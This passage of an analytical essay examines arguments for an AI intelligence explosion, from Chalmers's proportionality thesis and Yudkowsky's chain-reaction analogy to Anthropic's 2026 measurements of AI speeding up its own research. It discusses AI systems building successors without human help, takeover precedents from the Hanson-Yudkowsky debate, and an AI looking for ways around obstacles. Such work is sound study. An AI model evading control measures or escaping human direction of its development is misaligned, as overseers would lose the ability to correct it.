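| 20 years | 1.21 | 6.73 | No finite value |

With shrinking gains, capability is the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never gets past about 1.21. With steady gains, it doubles roughly every seven years for as long as the gains continue. With faster generations, the total time is 1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … = 1/(1 − 1/1.1) = 11 years, so infinitely many generations would fit into 11 years and capability would pass every finite level within that time. No physical machine could do that, but a line of machines could follow the curve for some time before hitting a limit.

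If complexity rises with capability, all three lines fit von Neumann's description of "explosive" synthesis, in which each machine produces others more complex than itself. The lines are also identical at the end of the first year, so news that an AI system has designed a slightly better one is compatible with any of them.

The fastest line depends on every part of the work speeding up. If each generation also needs a month for something that a better designer cannot speed up, such as manufacturing chips, there can be at most 12 generations a year. Growth can then be no faster than exponential, though it can still be very fast, with capability multiplying by up to 1.1¹², or about 3.1, each year.

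Yampolskiy's paper on self-improving software has an example of shrinking gains. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and some compilers also make the program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can optimise its own code. Yampolskiy suggests, using illustrative figures, that the first application might make the compiler 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, with no further gain after a few more. The gains shrink because the new compiler runs faster but uses the same methods of optimisation, so it finds little that the old one missed.

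Yampolskiy also reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that limits how much complexity a line of programs can gain when each program writes the next without outside information. A program's complexity here is the length of the shortest text that specifies it. The first program and the number *n* are enough to specify the *n*th program, because one can run the line forward from the first. Writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits, so the millionth program needs only about 20 more digits than the first. Myhill's theorem provers are an example, since they differ only in a single number.

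Mahoney's limit strictly constrains complexity but constrains ability much less, because a short program can be very capable and real systems take in data from the outside world. The limit still makes it doubtful that a runaway improvement in intelligence would consist of rising complexity in this sense.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's short passage into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the cleverest person, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

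1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system could stop them. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

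To support the second premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend to make something more intelligent. Biological reproduction is his example of a method that is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it would not produce cleverer babies. Machine learning is more promising, since people can change the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

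Chalmers's third premise describes the explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the amount by which its intelligence exceeds its creator's. Chalmers argues that AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, that AI₂ can do the same, and so on until one of these systems is an AI++. This depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

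Chalmers mentions that δ could be treated as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100. If every machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its maker, reaching that multiple takes 49 generations. At two years each, that is 98 years, which is hard to call "soon after". If each generation also takes proportionally less time than the one before, the same 49 generations take under 22 years.

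Proportionality therefore isn't enough to make growth fast, so Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He describes a separate "speed explosion", crediting the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce another that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical laws would limit this process, though perhaps only after speed and intelligence had gone far beyond human levels.

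In a 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate, and names Chalmers among its defenders. But on Chalmers's argument, steady gains would also lead to AI++ given enough time, so rejecting an explosion within a few years is not enough to refute him.

The main objection is that returns may diminish. Chalmers gives the example of successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. He replies that small differences in design ability often lead to large differences in what people design. Turing designed a computer, while an average person in his position would have designed nothing important. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might likewise bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 percent.

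This reply has two weaknesses. Turing's computer was a great achievement, but it was not a better designer than Turing, so the example doesn't show a designer producing a better designer. Diminishing returns also concern later generations, once the easy improvements have been made, and comparing two people at one moment gives no evidence about those generations. Chalmers's other reply seems stronger. He argues that a machine only slightly more intelligent than people, but much faster, could still have many of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

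In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper *The Singularity*. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers pointed out that his argument sets a minimum gain of δ at every step. This answers the objection logically but leaves open whether such a minimum exists. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

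Growth without a ceiling would not be enough for an explosion either, because the gains can shrink until growth is very slow. If successive generations improve capability by 10 percent, then 10/2, 10/3 and 10/4 percent, and so on, capability eventually passes every finite level. But it takes more than 600 generations to double and about six billion to increase tenfold.

Whether improvement appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers observes that an argument that works on one measure will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. Steady gains of 10 percent on one scale become equal additions on its logarithm, which look much less dramatic. He asks for a measure that agrees reasonably well with ordinary judgements of intelligence, and von Neumann had no comparable measure of complication.

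Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without a single measure of intelligence. It needs some ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and a link between that ability and something people care about. He suggests programming as an example. If better programmers could write still better ones, programming ability might grow rapidly, but scientific or social abilities would improve too only if they were correlated with it. He considers the strength of such links an open question.

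A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument in a way that isolates its doubtful step. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". The likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. A believer in the intelligence explosion can reply that machines, unlike pupils' brains, need not have fixed limits, but that is a further claim about how hard machines are to improve.

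Chalmers sets up the argument without using von Neumann's theory, and mentions von Neumann there only in connection with Ulam's recollection of the "singularity" remark. In his reply, Chalmers recalls that he at first thought he had come up with the intelligence explosion himself, in the early 1990s, but that he had certainly been exposed to Moravec's *Mind Children*. He came across the idea of a combined explosion of speed and intelligence in 1997, on AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's website.

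### Chain reactions in uranium and in minds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement a system gains when it uses an improvement to improve itself. He illustrated the question with a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

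In the first controlled chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, *k* was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, enough time for 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000. The pace was manageable because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons are released late, when other atoms break down. Yudkowsky points out that if the neutrons released immediately had reached a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

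Doubling takes about 1,160 generations in both cases. That amounts to two minutes in one case and a tenth of a second in the other only because the generations differ in length. A multiplication factor, like von Neumann's sentence, therefore does not determine how fast growth will be.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes for AI:

- In a "fizzle", improvements bring so little further improvement that the process dies out. He supposes, for example, that an AI receives only the logarithm of the work it invests. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work then bring a return of 6.908. Adding that return to the investment raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.
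- In "combustion", AI contributes gradually to a growing world economy, which might come to double in size every month to a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, though without Hanson's confirmation.
- In an "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or obtains much more hardware, improves quickly, and uses the improvement to do so again. It can reinvest its gains without first waiting for new chip factories, as prompt neutrons act without delay.

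Yudkowsky's argument for the explosion draws on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more evolution. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to enlarge or speed up their brains, as an AI could with its own hardware and software. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary part of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". At best, it suggests that intelligence was not getting much harder to increase over that range, and the increase came from natural selection rather than from minds redesigning themselves.

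Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI. He is right to be cautious, because all neutrons are alike, which makes a chain reaction a better model of machines that copy themselves than of machines that improve. Anyone who uses it to model improvement has to specify what corresponds to a neutron. Unlike uranium, which does nothing about a control rod, a capable AI might also look for a way around an obstacle. Fermi could calculate in advance when his pile would become critical, but Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands the design of minds well enough to do the same for AI.

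In 1950, Turing compared the way ideas multiply in a mind to a chain reaction in an atomic pile. He suggested that an idea put to most minds prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds it can lead to a whole theory. A machine like those few minds might produce mathematics endlessly without ever changing its own design, so it could pass Turing's threshold without passing Yudkowsky's or reaching von Neumann's critical size.

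In his account of the three outcomes, Yudkowsky mentions von Neumann only as a genius whose abilities an AI might match. In one outcome, the fizzle, even millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

### Hanson's objection and the first replicator

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the question on a blog in late 2008, in posts that make up much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began by noting that people use some tools to improve others, and that these improvements can form a loop, as when better computers help engineers design better computers. He thought such loops usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had lasted long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

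He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keep the results to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing, email and linked documents. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had apparently not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

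Hanson concluded that useful tools require a few large insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Yampolskiy reports a related point from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, that an AI might do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself in competition with a company such as Intel. On this view, improvement might still accelerate, but across a whole economy.

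Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a loop of mutual improvement can be too weak to sustain itself. It is weaker evidence about AI, because better tools saved the people in his loop time but did not make them more intelligent. Yudkowsky attributed much of the difference to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work.

Yudkowsky preferred biological precedents for a takeover to industrial ones. He asked Hanson how Engelbart's case differed from the two times something had successfully taken over the world, evidently meaning the first replicators and the human brain. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. But he noted that farming and industry had left less of a gap between winners and losers, mainly, he argued, because information leaked easily to competitors.

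The first replicator is a good precedent for the idea that a new process can outgrow everything around it. It spread by copying itself, which nothing in its surroundings could do before, so a small beginning could have an enormous effect. But its descendants improved through natural selection, which took more than three billion years to produce human beings, so the comparison doesn't suggest that improvement will be quick once it begins. The comparison also relies on the history of life and needs no theory of automata.

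### What AI companies measure

AI companies have recently begun to treat self-improvement as a practical matter. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2025 that it could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. The fullest case is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which relies on measurements of how much AI helps with AI research and mentions neither von Neumann nor self-reproducing automata.

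Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. It says this has not happened and is not inevitable. The definition includes the claim that a machine can find a better description, but not that each step speeds up the next, so a system that took ten years to develop each successor would still meet it.

These are some of Anthropic's figures for its own AI system, Claude:

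| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76%, May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judged success |
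| Speedup of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the test |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher went off course |

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also repeated the test of next steps at moments when the researcher had already chosen well, and there its models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

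The best evidence that AI can do more than write code is an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

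These results give some support to the claim that a machine can find improvements to systems like itself, but they are much less informative about acceleration. As evidence of acceleration, Anthropic relies mainly on the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

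Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, so only the drop in doubling time from seven months to four suggests faster-than-exponential growth. The three models Anthropic names do not show that drop by themselves. They handled tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that, which is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown either. The measure also counts tasks that a model completes half the time. A faster trend could come from more money, computers and researchers as well as from AI's own help.

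Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never became good at choosing research directions, because each person could direct far more work. It also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits this effect. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If choosing directions makes up 5 percent of the work and stays at its old speed, the whole job would become only 20 times as fast even if everything else took no time. That gain would be large, but it would happen only once. For the gains to keep compounding, AI would also have to speed up the remaining 5 percent, or each project would have to need less human direction.

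Anthropic has already met such a limit, since people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it. The company considers three possible futures:

- Progress stalls because research judgement does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short.
- AI does most of the work while people continue to set directions.
- AI systems build their successors by themselves.

It thinks AI development is probably heading into the second of these futures. It considers a stall unlikely because it has not yet seen progress slow on any ability it can measure. That reason is sensible but not strong, since shrinking gains can look steady early on.

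If AI systems built their successors by themselves, Anthropic expects that the pace of improvement would depend on the supply of computing power and how efficiently the systems used it. Better software can use existing chips more efficiently, but making more chips requires factories, materials and energy. Anthropic suggests that advanced robots might soon follow such systems. Robots that could build chip factories and more robots would do physically what von Neumann's constructor does on paper, and could increase the supply of computing power. How fast they could do so would depend on mining, manufacturing and energy supply.
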